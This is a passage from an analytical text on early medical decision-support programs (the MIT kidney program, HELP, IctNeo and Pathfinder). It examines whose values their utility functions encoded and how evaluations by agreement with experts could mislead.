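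Two sets of MIT teaching slides, both based on a 1973 report by Gorry's group, show how the program used such numbers. The three results have the values given earlier: 5,000 for improved, −2,500 for unchanged and −5,000 for worse. *Simple Probabilistic Reasoning*, from the Harvard-MIT Division of Health Sciences and Technology, also includes the chances of each result when a doctor gives steroids. The table below shows these chances for three of its diseases, with the expected utility calculated from them.

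| Disease | Improved | Unchanged | Worse | Expected utility of steroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute tubular necrosis (death of cells in the kidney's tubules) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1,500 |
| Acute glomerulonephritis (inflammation of the kidney's filters) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Functional acute renal failure (too little blood reaching a sound kidney) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | −3,625 |

The program would compare the expected utility of steroids for glomerulonephritis with that of each other treatment. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so an expected utility of 0 does not mean that steroids have no effect.

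The program also subtracts a "toll" for each test or treatment the patient undergoes. For an arteriogram of the kidney, an X-ray image of its arteries taken through a tube in the groin, the toll is 800 if the patient has functional renal failure or either of two other diseases, and 500 otherwise. The scale has 10,000 points from worst to best, so 500 points equal a 5 per cent chance of getting worse instead of improving. Anyone who accepts the toll should be willing to run that additional risk to avoid the arteriogram, or an 8 per cent risk where the toll is 800. A patient who minds needles and hospitals less than the specialist expected would refuse that risk.

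The model adds the tolls of the tests together, so a second invasive test counts for as much as it would have alone, even if the first has already exhausted the patient. A biopsy's toll is also the same whether the patient recovers or deteriorates. Ordinary questions have no toll, although the program is designed to ask few of them.

This model has no separate outcome for death, which is surprising for a disease that kills. The Harvard-MIT slides contain another example, labelled as different from the kidney program, which values death after surgery for a blocked urinary tract at 0, a remaining blockage at 600, success with complications at 900 and a perfect result at 1,000. On that scale, a remaining blockage is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a perfect result and a 40 per cent chance of death. The kidney model puts every kind of deterioration under "worse", so a patient cannot use it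 to say how much more they fear dying than living with damaged kidneys.

Neither set of slides attributes the three round values to the specialist, so the slides are good evidence for the form of the utility model but weaker evidence for anyone's preferences. Gorry's own account is more definite about the source, and it suggests that the choice of expert mattered. The program matched specialists' decisions in about 90 per cent of cases or more, and when the group used knowledge from each of two experts, the program agreed more closely with the expert who had supplied the knowledge than the other expert did. The two men may have disagreed about values, but they may equally have disagreed about medicine, since each had supplied probabilities as well as utilities.

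Gorry worried about the shortage of doctors in rural areas and depressed parts of cities, and hoped that programs of this kind would help people far from any specialist. He imagined a new kind of health worker in these places who would treat patients under a computer's guidance. If that had happened, one kidney specialist's attitude to pain, cost and risk would have guided the care of people who had never met him and who lived very differently. His knowledge of kidneys would have been just as good there, but a patient who had to pay for a test from a small income might have disagreed with him about whether it was worth the price.

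By 1972 Gorry had another reason to doubt the method. His experts knew many useful facts and short procedures that did not fit into simple probabilities or utilities. He wrote that a builder could add such knowledge by adjusting the numbers until the program gave the answer a doctor would have reached by a shorter route, but he objected that this was indirect and would become frustrating as the knowledge grew. It also makes the utilities less reliable as a record of values. If a builder lowers the utility of a treatment until the program stops recommending it to the wrong patients, the new number is no longer anyone's answer to a question about preferences, although it looks like one. Gorry moved on to a program that accepted if-then statements from doctors, much as MYCIN's builders did.

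Other analysts used explicit utilities without building a general program. In *Decision Analysis in Individual Clinical Decision Making*, Beck and Pliskin (1976) analysed one physician's decision about a particular patient with kidney disease. The physician supplied all the probabilities, because the patient's condition was too specific for published figures, as well as explicit trade-offs between length and quality of life. The analysis therefore fitted the patient's medical condition far better than a general program could, but the values in it were still the physician's. The usual excuse for not asking patients, that it would take too long, is much less convincing when there is only one patient.

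### An appendectomy priced in dollars

HELP used facts about each patient where the kidney program had used an expert's preferences. Homer Warner described the system in a 1979 book, and the slides from MIT OpenCourseWare reproduce two of his charts and the code HELP used to advise on removing an appendix. One part of the code estimates the probability of appendicitis from the patient's history, the white blood cell count and whether the lower right abdomen hurts when the doctor releases pressure on it. The other part calculates the operation's value in dollars.

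To estimate the utility of appendectomy in dollars, the module first uses the patient's age and sex to get a life expectancy. It divides the patient's salary by 365 to get a daily wage. It also looks up the percentage of normal activity the patient's job requires, apparently to estimate how many working days the patient would lose under each outcome, since a roofer needs longer to recover than a clerk. The code combines these with fixed sums, including 1,800 and 900, which look like hospital bills, and produces a message with the estimate. If the estimate is negative, the module stops.

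The result depends on how likely appendicitis is. Let B be the benefit of operating on a patient who has appendicitis, and C the harm of operating on one who does not. Operating has the higher expected utility when the probability of appendicitis, p, satisfies

p · B > (1 − p) · C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which acting has higher expected utility than waiting. Warner's charts plot the utility of operating minus that of not operating against p, and the threshold is where each line crosses zero. One chart has separate lines for salaries of $8,000, $16,000 and $35,000, and for a day of good health worth either $70 or $140.

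A small example with invented figures shows how salary can move the threshold. Suppose that an operation costs $900 and a week of the patient's time. Untreated appendicitis costs two weeks of illness and adds a 1 per cent risk of death, which is within the range on Warner's other chart. For a patient with 40 years to live, that risk amounts to an average loss of 146 days, so leaving the appendix in costs 160 days altogether. Let v be the value of one day, made up of the daily wage and the value of a day of good health. Operating is then worthwhile when

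p > (900 + 7v) / 160v

| Salary | Threshold with a healthy day worth $70 | Threshold with a healthy day worth $140 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 8.4% |
| $8,000 | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| $16,000 | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| $35,000 | 7.8% | 6.8% |

Two patients have the same symptoms, life expectancy and risk of dying, but one earns $35,000 and the other earns $8,000. If a healthy day is worth $70 and the probability of appendicitis is 9 per cent, the calculation favours operating on the higher-paid patient and waiting with the lower-paid one. It favours operating on the lower-paid patient only when the probability of appendicitis is higher.

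The fixed bill causes the whole difference. If the operation were free, v would cancel out and the threshold would be 7/160, or 4.4 per cent, for everyone, because a higher wage raises the cost of a week in bed, a longer illness and an early death in the same proportion. Pathfinder had a similar problem with laboratory tests, whose price is the same for every patient, however much they would pay to avoid a small risk of death.

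A reasonable argument for including wages is that patients who miss work lose money, and would probably take that into account if they were deciding for themselves. HELP at least allowed for differences in patients' circumstances, which Pathfinder's single set of utilities did not. An unnecessary week in bed could be a serious harm to a patient with an uncertain diagnosis and no sick pay.

But a wage is a poor measure of that harm. An extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so losing $150 in wages may hurt a worker with no savings more than losing $700 hurts a manager. Yet a calculation in dollars counts the manager's loss as more than four times as large. It also undervalues the time of people without a salary, such as pensioners, students and stay-at-home parents. These groups have the highest thresholds in the table. Wages count most heavily when the module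 compares deaths, because the code applies the daily wage alongside the patient's remaining life expectancy. If it adds wages for every day lost to death, as the example does, it counts a well-paid person's death as worse than a badly paid person's at the same age.

This code uses the patient's age, sex, job and salary, but not the patient's preferences. The value of a healthy day is labelled "assumed" in the chart's caption. Warner plotted two values, $70 and $140, so he evidently saw that the choice was open. Over 40 years of good health, $70 a day comes to about $1 million, or $1 per micromort, and $140 a day comes to $2 per micromort. Nathwani's price for avoiding risk was much higher, at $20 per micromort, although part of that gap is inflation between 1979 and 1988. Warner's figures are similar to those that American federal agencies were using for a whole population by the late 1980s.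 That makes them more defensible as a general assumption than one pathologist's price, but they still do not show what a particular patient with a sore abdomen would pay.

### Six concerns about a jaundiced baby

Deciding whose values to use is harder for newborn jaundice, because the patient cannot answer questions. Many babies turn yellow in their first days because the liver does not yet clear a pigment called bilirubin. This is usually harmless, but very high levels can cause irreversible brain damage or death. Doctors treat jaundice with phototherapy, which uses special lights to break down the pigment, or in dangerous cases with an exchange transfusion, which replaces the baby's blood and is risky. They disagree about when to start each treatment.

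The neonatology service of the Gregorio Marañón Hospital in Madrid wanted help with these decisions, and a group at the city's Technical University built an influence diagram called IctNeo. It covers the decision to admit the baby and then several rounds of treatment over three or four days. The hospital hoped to lower its costs, time the treatments better and take the preferences of parents and doctors into account.

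Bielza, Gómez-Olmedo and colleagues (1998), in *IctNeo system for jaundice management*, set out six things that a treatment could affect:

- the economic cost
- the "social cost", mainly the inconvenience to parents of visiting the baby every day
- the "emotional cost" of interrupting the bond between parents and baby
- the risks of being in hospital, such as infection
- injuries from the treatment
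- injuries from high bilirubin

All six are grouped under a single goal, the "global well-being of the newborn". That heading is misleading, because the baby gains nothing when the hospital saves money, and parents' daily journeys are a burden on the parents. A hospital can reasonably consider both, but it should be clear that these are other people's interests and may conflict with the baby's.

The social cost may also combine two different concerns. The 1998 paper bases it on the mother's place of residence and "cultural level", which it says determine whether the hospital could send some mild cases home. A long journey to the hospital is a reason to discharge the baby, since it makes visits harder. The mother's education seems to matter for another reason, perhaps how far the doctors trust her to watch the baby at home, and for some families that would be a reason to keep the baby in.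 A parent could agree that daily visits were a nuisance without agreeing that her education should affect her baby's admission.

In *Structural, elicitation and computational issues faced when solving complex decision making problems*, Bielza, Gómez and colleagues (2000) describe a utility function that used a numerical range for cost and scales devised with doctors for the other five concerns. Parents also helped devise the two scales that concerned them, inconvenience and bonding. Assigning a separate utility to every combination of levels would have required 5,400 numbers, so the group looked for a formula that could combine six shorter judgements.

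Such a formula is valid only if the preferences have a certain structure, and the group tested this in several sessions with three doctors, who answered jointly. For example, the doctors' preferences among gambles about injuries stayed the same when the cost, the family's separation and the risks of the stay changed. The doctors found one of the standard comparisons too complicated to answer, so the group replaced it with a simpler test based on coin tosses. In one toss, the baby suffers either low levels of both treatment injury and bilirubin injury or high levels of both. In the other, the baby suffers a high level of one and a low level of the other, and the toss decides which is high. Someone who finds the two tosses equally good can add the injuries together, because having both is no worse than the sum of having each.

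The group therefore added the two kinds of injury, and did the same with inconvenience and bonding. That left four utilities, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best: u₁ for cost, u₂ for the separation of baby and parents, u₃ for the risks of the stay, and u₄ for injuries. The tests showed that the overall utility u had to be either a weighted sum of these or a multiplicative function, which in its compact form is

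1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁·u₁)(1 + k·k₂·u₂)(1 + k·k₃·u₃)(1 + k·k₄·u₄)

Each weight kᵢ is the overall utility of an outcome with concern i at its best and all the others at their worst. A weighted sum would have been enough if the weights added up to 1, but they add up to only 0.430, which makes k positive (6.329). More than half of the utility of a perfect outcome therefore comes from several concerns going well together, and one very bad result reduces the benefit of good results on the others.

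The weights are hard to interpret by themselves, so the last column of the table gives the overall utility calculated from the formula when one concern is at its worst and the others are perfect.

| Concern | Weight | Overall utility if only this goes as badly as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Economic cost | 0.109 | 0.53 |
| Separation of baby and parents | 0.031 | 0.81 |
| Risks of the hospital stay | 0.181 | 0.38 |
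| Injuries from treatment or bilirubin | 0.109 | 0.53 |

Cost and injuries have the same weight. Taken literally, this means that a baby who escapes all injury at the highest cost is as good an outcome as one who suffers the worst injuries of both kinds at no cost. The risks of the stay have more weight than the injuries. Harm from treatment makes up 0.558 of the injury weight and harm from bilirubin 0.442. On the cost curve that Bielza and colleagues fitted, which runs from 0 to 1,260, the worst bilirubin injury alone is as bad as a cost of about 710, and the worst treatment injury about 850.

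Equal weights do not mean that these doctors cared equally about money and injury in general, because weights depend on the ranges of the scales. The top of the cost scale is the cost of a few days' care for one baby. Equal weights might make sense if it were a ruinous sum. Bilirubin can cause permanent brain damage, and if the top of the bilirubin scale stands for that, it is hard to believe the three doctors would have endorsed the trade if asked directly.

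The questions used to set the weights may explain the result. For cost, a doctor compared two options. The first was a baby with the worst possible outcome in every respect except an average bill. The second was a lottery that gave a perfect outcome with probability p and the worst outcome in every respect otherwise. The doctor named the p at which the two seemed equally good. If the average bill lies halfway along the scale, the published weight corresponds to an answer of about 7 per cent. A doctor who gives that answer would give up a 6 per cent chance of a perfectly healthy baby to halve the bill for a baby certain to suffer the worst injuries.

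Few doctors would knowingly choose that. They probably found such an extreme case hard to imagine and gave a small number that seemed about right. The formula uses this number for every baby, including the great majority for whom nothing has gone badly wrong. Mistakes are also harder to find when three doctors answer together, because one may have objected and then accepted the others' figure. The axioms of expected utility concern one person's preferences, and the doctors' joint answer may differ from what any of them would have said alone.

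The group allowed for errors. It accepted imprecise answers when setting the curves and weights, so that it could study how much the recommendations depended on them, and it designed the program so that users could change the utility function without rewriting the rest. In 1998 it also planned a tool to let other hospitals construct their own utilities. This was sensible, since a hospital in a region where parents live far away might well value short stays more.

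Parents had a limited part in the published function. They helped to define the steps on the scales for inconvenience and bonding, and the fitted curves for both drop sharply at the first step. Halfway along, the utility has fallen to 0.24 for inconvenience and 0.30 for bonding, whereas the first step on either injury scale lowers the utility by less than 15 per cent. So the function treats even a moderate disturbance of family life as most of the possible harm in that respect. The doctors' answers then set the weight of that whole harm at 0.031, the smallest of the four weights. Parents had no reported say in how this harm was weighed against money or the risk of infection.

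The 2000 paper does not describe anyone asking parents how bad an injury to their child would be. Doctors have seen more injured newborns than most parents have, but parents would live with a brain-damaged child for decades, and they normally make a baby's decisions. Both groups would be judging injuries on behalf of someone who cannot yet have an opinion, so there is no obvious reason to ask only one of them.

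Gómez, Bielza and colleagues (2007) write in *A Graphical Decision-Theoretic Model for Neonatal Jaundice* that they interviewed both parents and doctors to elicit the utility function, and they count the parents' point of view among the system's attractions. This could describe the earlier work, in which parents helped with two scales and doctors set the weights, or a later round of interviews in which parents did more. The paper also reports fewer aggressive treatments and shorter stays after the hospital began the project. Families would probably welcome both changes, but doctors might have made them whatever the weights were, because they had thought harder about jaundice.

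### Who supplied the values and whose interests counted

The people who supply a system's utilities can differ from the people whose interests count. In IctNeo, doctors decided how much weight to give a burden that fell on parents. In HELP, a patient's earnings affected the advice, although nobody had asked what the patient wanted. The table includes Pathfinder for comparison.

| System or analysis | Decision | Source of the utilities | Parties whose interests counted |
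|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | What to observe next in a lymph-node biopsy | One pathologist, imagining himself as the patient | The patient; whoever pays for tests |
| MIT kidney program | Tests and treatment for acute renal failure | A kidney specialist, choosing among lotteries | The patient; the staff and payers, through the cost of tests |
| Beck and Pliskin's analysis | Treatment of one patient with kidney disease | That patient's physician | The patient, in length and quality of life |
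| HELP | Whether to remove an appendix | The patient's age, sex, job and salary, with an assumed value for a healthy day | The patient, including lost wages; whoever pays the hospital |
| IctNeo | Admission and treatment of a jaundiced newborn | Three doctors for the weights; doctors and parents for the scales of inconvenience and bonding | The baby, the parents and the hospital |

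## Tests of agreement with experts on recorded cases

The builders of the MIT kidney program and of Pathfinder tested their systems by running them on cases and comparing the results with a specialist's judgement. Such tests are cheap and put no patient at risk, and both programs did well. But Pathfinder already contained the knowledge and utilities of Nathwani, the specialist who judged it, and the kidney program also contained its experts' judgements. A high score may therefore show only that the builders had copied those judgements accurately.

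### The kidney program's 90 per cent

Betaque and Gorry reported about 90 per cent agreement with specialists in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem*, and Gorry reported over 90 per cent a year later. The agreement covered treatments as well as diagnoses, so the utilities could have affected the result. They could hardly have done so in the MIT group's earlier tests on bone tumours and congenital heart disease, where the program did as well as experienced doctors but only had to name a disease.

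A program can also match a doctor nine times out of ten because most of the choices are easy. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the version that Gorry's group described in 1973 covered 14 diseases and chose among 27 questions, three invasive tests and eight treatments. Four of the diseases together accounted for 85 per cent of the probability before the program asked anything. Gorry wrote that the evaluations were "strongly biased in favor of the program". With so few diseases, such rigid definitions and those particular tests and treatments, a simple search through the options worked well. He doubted that this approach would work for real patients, given their complexity.

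One of the program's failures supports his doubt. A patient had acute glomerulonephritis and severe high blood pressure, which seldom accompanies it. The program made the correct diagnosis and chose the same treatment for the kidney disease as the physicians, but the physicians also treated the blood pressure. The program assumed that each patient had a single disease and looked for the treatment that suited it, so changing the utilities would not have made it treat a second problem separately. Tests on recorded cases are good at exposing such gaps in a model.

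Tests of agreement can also show whose judgement a program contains. The kidney program agreed with the expert whose judgements it was using more closely than a second expert did, so the builders had evidently captured something particular to each man, not just what kidney specialists have in common. But if two experts disagree about some patients, a program that copies the first perfectly must disagree with the second about those patients, so its score depends on which expert acts as judge. Neither score would show whose advice a patient would prefer.

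Albert thought that agreement with experts was only limited evidence that such programs made the best decisions. He also cited experiments in which experts estimated probabilities reliably when the utilities were fixed, but seemed to choose inconsistently when the probabilities were fixed and the utilities varied. If a specialist weighs the risk of a biopsy differently from one week to the next, a program with constant utilities cannot match every one of those choices, and some of the mismatches will be due to the specialist's own lapses.

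Some studies avoid this problem by scoring decisions with utilities that someone stated beforehand. Albert describes a 1974 study by Fryback that did so. The study found that decision analysis clearly improved the decisions, but did not show that patients fared better. Pathfinder's builders scored their program in a similar way.

### Inferential loss

Counting matching diagnoses treats every error as equally serious. Pathfinder's builders therefore measured inferential loss, the expected utility a patient loses by receiving the program's diagnosis instead of the reference diagnosis, which the test treats as correct.

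The calculation starts from two sets of probabilities for the same patient. Let p_PF(d) be Pathfinder's probability for disease d, and p_ref(d) the reference probability. As before, u(d, k) is the utility of having disease d and being diagnosed with disease k. Pathfinder's diagnosis, k_PF, is the k that gives the highest value of Σ_d p_PF(d) · u(d, k). The reference diagnosis, k_ref, is the k that gives the highest value of Σ_d p_ref(d) · u(d, k). The inferential loss is then

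IL = Σ_d p_ref(d) · u(d, k_ref) − Σ_d p_ref(d) · u(d, k_PF)

Both sums use the reference probabilities, on the assumption that these are the best available. By definition, k_ref is the best diagnosis under those probabilities, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever the two diagnoses agree.

The invented utilities from the earlier example of mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease illustrate this. They make Hodgkin's disease the better diagnosis whenever its probability is above about 0.077. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.9 for mononucleosis and 0.1 for Hodgkin's disease. Naming Hodgkin's disease then has an expected utility of 0.935, and naming mononucleosis has one of 0.92. A program that assigns Hodgkin's disease a probability of 0.15 is off by 0.05 but still names it, so its loss is zero. A program that assigns it 0.05 is off by the same amount but names mononucleosis,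 so its loss is 0.935 − 0.92 = 0.015, or 15,000 micromorts.

### Fifty-three referred cases

Heckerman and Nathwani used the measure to compare two versions of Pathfinder. The simpler version treated all findings as independent given the disease, while the fuller one had arrows between related findings. They took cases in sequence from a library of those that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani, so the cases were probably at least as hard as those for which a general pathologist would consult a program. They selected more than 100 cases but had time to use only the first 53.

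A community pathologist, Doyen Nguyen, examined the tissue without expensive laboratory tests and entered what she saw into both versions. When she was unsure, she could look at the observations the programs recommended or consult a library of more than 4,000 images. The builders chose her because she knew the field and most of Pathfinder's vocabulary. She had recently been a fellow under Nathwani and had identified the findings for an earlier test of the program, so her descriptions were probably closer to his than a typical user's would have been.

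Nathwani then received her list of findings for each case and the probabilities from both versions, unlabeled and in random order. He rated each set of probabilities from 0 to 10 in answer to the question "how accurately does the distribution reflect your beliefs?" For the reference, he assigned his own probabilities to the diseases using the list of findings, without looking at the tissue. His utilities then determined the reference diagnosis, Pathfinder's diagnosis and the loss.

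| Measure | Simpler version | Fuller version | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating out of 10 (standard deviation) | 7.99 (2.32) | 8.94 (1.51) | 0.007 |
| Diagnoses that matched the reference | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 | not given |
| Mean inferential loss in micromorts (standard deviation) | 340 (1,684) | 16 (104) | 0.08 |

The significance level is the chance of a more extreme difference if the scores had been assigned to the two versions at random. The level of 0.007 for the ratings is strong evidence that the fuller version was better, but the level of 0.08 for the losses is only suggestive, since researchers usually require 0.05 or less.

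To find the causes of the improvement, the builders also examined every case in which the two ratings differed by more than 1.5. The fuller version was rated higher in 12 of these cases and the simpler one in three. The arrows between findings contributed in eight of the 12, but Nguyen had reported related findings in only three of those eight. In the other five, the arrows had already helped Nathwani give better probabilities. For the simpler version, he had to say directly how often large lymphoid cells have each colour in each disease. For the fuller one, he first said which kinds of large cell appear in the disease and then what colour each kind has, so he no longer had to average over the kinds in his head.

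In two cases the fuller version did better partly because Nathwani had learned more. He had told the builders that clusters of epithelioid histiocytes, a type of immune cell, never appear in most of the diseases. While testing an earlier Pathfinder, he unexpectedly noticed small numbers of these clusters, and he watched for them in his daily work over the following year. In one of the three cases where the simpler version did better, the builders had changed a probability from zero and forgotten to add other probabilities that depended on it.

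The causes the builders identified all concern medical knowledge or how they recorded it. Both versions use the same utilities, so comparing the versions cannot show whether those utilities were good.

The losses also came from very few patients. The simpler version had no loss in 47 cases, so its mean of 340 micromorts implies a total of about 18,000 over the other six. For the standard deviation to be 1,684, one patient must account for between 8,500 and 12,100 of that total. Without that patient, the mean loss would be between about 115 and 180. The fuller version's losses total about 850 micromorts, of which roughly 700 must come from one patient.

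### The value of the improvement in dollars

The fuller version reduced the mean loss from 340 to 16 micromorts, a difference of 324. At Nathwani's price of $20 per micromort, this reduction is worth $6,480 per case to the patient, which Heckerman and Nathwani give as approximately $6,000. The fuller version took about 40 hours longer to build, which cost $16,000 at the builders' combined rate of $400 an hour. They concluded that the benefit would exceed the cost of the extra work after three cases.

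The dollar figure depends on a price that seems to have changed. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman 2013), first presented at a workshop in 1988, gave the same expert's price as $10 per micromort. The questions were the same in both accounts, and neither explains why the median answer doubled. At $10, the improvement is worth $3,240 per case. At the $1 to $2 that federal agencies were converging on in the late 1980s, it is worth $324 to $648, and the extra work pays for itself after 25 to 50 cases. A program for use in many hospitals would soon reach that number, so the builders were probably right that the work was worthwhile, even if the patient's benefit was far below $6,000.

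The conversion is also weak because Howard's model supports a fixed price per micromort only for small risks. The patient who accounts for about half or more of the simpler version's total lost at least 8,500 micromorts, which is far above that range. At $20 per micromort, avoiding that loss would cost at least $170,000, which most people could not afford.

Heckerman and Nathwani present the losses as approximate. Their calculation assumes that a pathologist who uses Pathfinder always accepts its diagnosis, which they say is false. A competent user would catch some of the worst mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of the fuller version.

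### Why the expert's ratings and the patient's losses differed

The earlier test that Heckerman presented in 1988 also showed the gap between Nathwani's ratings and the losses. It compared three ways of combining the same probabilities from Nathwani: ordinary probability theory with the independence assumption, the odds method, which was close to the way MYCIN combined its certainty factors, and a method adapted from the Dempster–Shafer theory.

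For this test, Heckerman selected 26 referred cases, each with a different diagnosis. He dropped two because Nathwani found the lists of findings confusing and two of the methods ruled out every disease. Because the selection favoured rare diseases, he weighted the averages by how common each disease was. The program named the most probable disease, except in the second row of the table, where it used the utilities to choose.

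| Method | Mean rating out of 10 | Matches with the reference | Mean loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability theory, most probable disease | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Probability theory, highest expected utility | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 811 |
| Odds method | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Adapted Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

Nathwani rated ordinary probability theory more than a point higher than the odds method, yet patients diagnosed by either method would have had the same average loss. The odds method usually spread the probability more evenly over the diseases, which looked wrong to an expert who was fairly sure of his diagnosis. Heckerman attributed the difference between the ratings and the losses to experts' hypersensitivity to errors, since their integrity is at stake.

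A very low rating can also be hard to interpret. Nathwani gave the probabilities from the adapted Dempster–Shafer method almost no credit, although the method led to the reference diagnosis in half the cases. Judging by its mean loss, which came from the other half, using the method instead of probability theory would have been about as bad for a patient as an additional 1 per cent risk of death.

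Ratings are still useful to someone building a program. Nathwani needed less than a minute per case to rate all three methods, whereas the utilities for this early test took about 20 hours of his time. A small difference in ratings can also point to an error in the program that would matter in another field of medicine. The loss is the more relevant measure for patients, provided they share the utilities used to calculate it.

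### The claim that Pathfinder equalled its expert

Heckerman and Nathwani concluded they had strong evidence that the fuller version was at least as accurate as Nathwani. Its mean loss, 16 micromorts, was small. If two weeks of needless antibiotics are as bad as 5 micromorts, as in the earlier example, that loss is about as bad as six weeks of them.

However, the reference in this test was Nathwani's own opinion, and he had also supplied the program's probabilities. A more obvious reference would have been the patient's actual disease, which pathologists establish through an expert's examination of the tissue, expensive tests or the later course of the illness. The builders considered this and gave two reasons against it.

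The builders' first reason was that a good decision can have a bad outcome. If the findings really give a 0.7 chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 0.3 chance of mononucleosis, a program that reports those figures is right, even when the patient turns out to have mononucleosis. They did not think this problem was serious, because such bad luck evens out over many cases.

The second reason was more important. Experts often recognise a lymph-node disease at a glance, and when asked to list what they saw, they mostly report the features that confirm their diagnosis. Any version of the program does well with such a list. Non-specialists overlook or misread some features, and no program can recover the true disease from a misleading list. In a separate study, the builders found that these errors completely hid the difference between the two versions when they used the true disease as the reference.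 Asking Nathwani to judge from the same imperfect list removed the problem.

This was a sensible choice for comparing two versions of one program. It is much less suitable for comparing the program with the expert, because it cannot detect errors they share. If Nathwani had still believed that histiocyte clusters never appear in most of the diseases, Pathfinder would have encoded the same belief. The two would have agreed about patients with such clusters, and the loss would have been zero however many of the diagnoses were wrong.

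Another program's results suggest that experts' estimates can be badly wrong. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise what de Dombal's group found using a similar probabilistic method for appendicitis in the 1970s and 1980s. The program performed poorly with experts' estimates of the probabilities, but better than doctors with statistics from real patients. When the group moved it to a different hospital, it did badly again until they retrained it on local figures. The version that used experts' estimates could still have looked excellent in a test of agreement with those experts.

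Heckerman and Nathwani answer that their design was, if anything, unfair to Pathfinder. Nathwani's loss was defined as zero in every case, so the program could match him but never do better. They also point out that if he had analysed a case at length, his probabilities might have ended up closer to Pathfinder's than to his own first impression. The test would still have counted the difference between Pathfinder's probabilities and that first impression as Pathfinder's error.

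The reply is fair for the three mismatches, since Pathfinder may have been right in any of them. It does not address the other 50 cases, where the program and the expert agreed but may sometimes both have been wrong.

The earlier test also gives the builders some support. Nathwani assigned his probabilities again after seeing the results of the three methods. His first answers, measured against the second set, had a mean loss of 84 micromorts, which was not a significant difference. This figure cannot be compared directly with Pathfinder's 16, because the cases and utilities were different, but it suggests that the program differed from Nathwani no more than his own two sets of answers differed from each other.

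The statistical argument for equality is weaker. Heckerman and Nathwani compared the fuller version's losses with a loss of zero for the expert in every case, and found a 12.5 per cent chance of a difference at least as large if the losses had fallen at random. This result is not statistically significant, but that does not prove that the fuller version equalled the expert, particularly when almost all the data are zeros.

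The figure of 12.5 per cent is also what a test would give if it swapped the labels "Pathfinder" and "expert" at random within each case. Swapping changes nothing in the 50 cases where both losses are zero. The difference is as large as the one observed only if all three remaining losses fall to Pathfinder, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125. If the figure was calculated this way, the size of the losses did not affect it. The test would still have given 12.5 per cent if Pathfinder had missed a curable cancer in each of the three cases. Even four disastrous mismatches would have given 6.25 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

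The number of matches is therefore better evidence than the test. Pathfinder closely reproduced Nathwani's judgement, with three mismatches in 53 cases. But the sample was small, so the true mismatch rate on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent, and some of those mismatches might be serious.

### A perfect score and an unwilling patient

The evaluation used Nathwani's utilities, together with probabilities, to choose both Pathfinder's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis, and then used the same utilities to calculate the loss when the two differed. The loss therefore does not test the utilities. If Pathfinder's probabilities match the reference probabilities, both calculations select the same diagnosis and the loss is zero, whatever the utilities are.

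In the Hodgkin's disease example, suppose the program and the reference both assign the disease a probability of 0.1. With the invented utilities, both diagnoses are Hodgkin's disease, so the loss is zero. But suppose the patient dreads needless chemotherapy, and her utility for being treated for Hodgkin's disease when she has only mononucleosis is 0.90 instead of 0.95. For her, a diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.89, while a diagnosis of mononucleosis still has 0.92. She would lose 0.03, or 30,000 micromorts, by accepting the diagnosis that received a perfect score.

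Conflicts of this kind may be uncommon in lymph-node pathology when the pathologist has recorded all the important findings. In the earlier test, using the utilities to choose a diagnosis instead of naming the most probable disease reduced the mean loss by only 20 micromorts. Heckerman explained that in 20 of the 24 cases, 95 per cent of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis. Patients with very different preferences would probably accept the same diagnosis in most such cases. So frequent matches are weak evidence that the program has the right utilities, because a program that ignored them when choosing would have matched almost as often.

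After the earlier test, Heckerman suggested that future studies take the utilities from a clinician who might better understand what a typical patient wants. That would have removed some of the circularity, since the same person would no longer have supplied both the medical knowledge and the values, but a clinician would still have been judging on patients' behalf.

The formula for inferential loss works with anyone's utilities, so Pathfinder's builders could have explained the consequences of the main errors to people who had undergone a lymph-node biopsy and elicited their utilities. They could then have used those utilities to choose the reference diagnoses and rescore the same 53 cases. Pathfinder's own diagnoses would have stayed the same, and any increase in the loss would have measured how much those patients stood to lose by accepting advice based on Nathwani's preferences.

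## What happens to the advice when the utilities change

Pathfinder's test on 53 cases used the same utilities to choose both the program's diagnosis and the reference, so it could not show how much a wrong utility would matter. A sensitivity analysis can show this by keeping the probabilities fixed, changing the utilities and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it stays the same for every plausible patient, it hardly matters whose utilities the program contains. The teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe sensitivity analyses as "often more important than result".

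### The treatment threshold

When a doctor can only treat or wait and is unsure about only one disease, the advice changes when the probability of disease, p, crosses the treatment threshold, as in the appendicitis example. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the formula for it in 1975:

p* = C / (B + C)

B and C are each a difference between two utilities:

- B, the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, is the utility of being sick and treated minus that of being sick and untreated.
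- C, the cost of treating a patient who does not have it, is the utility of being well and untreated minus that of being well and treated.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/C), which shows that only the ratio of B to C matters. Two people with different values for B and C will therefore get the same advice if their ratios are equal. HELP's thresholds for removing an appendix moved with salary because salary changed this ratio.

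In this example, diagnosing Hodgkin's disease counts as treating, and diagnosing mononucleosis counts as waiting. The patient from the earlier example, here called the willing patient, would tolerate unnecessary treatment fairly easily. A second patient, the reluctant one, dreads chemotherapy. Compared with the willing patient, she would find unnecessary chemotherapy much worse and necessary chemotherapy somewhat worse. The figures for both patients are invented.

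| | Willing patient | Reluctant patient |
|---|---|---|
| Has mononucleosis, program names mononucleosis | 1 | 1 |
| Has mononucleosis, program names Hodgkin's disease | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Has Hodgkin's disease, program names Hodgkin's disease | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Has Hodgkin's disease, program names mononucleosis | 0.20 | 0.20 |
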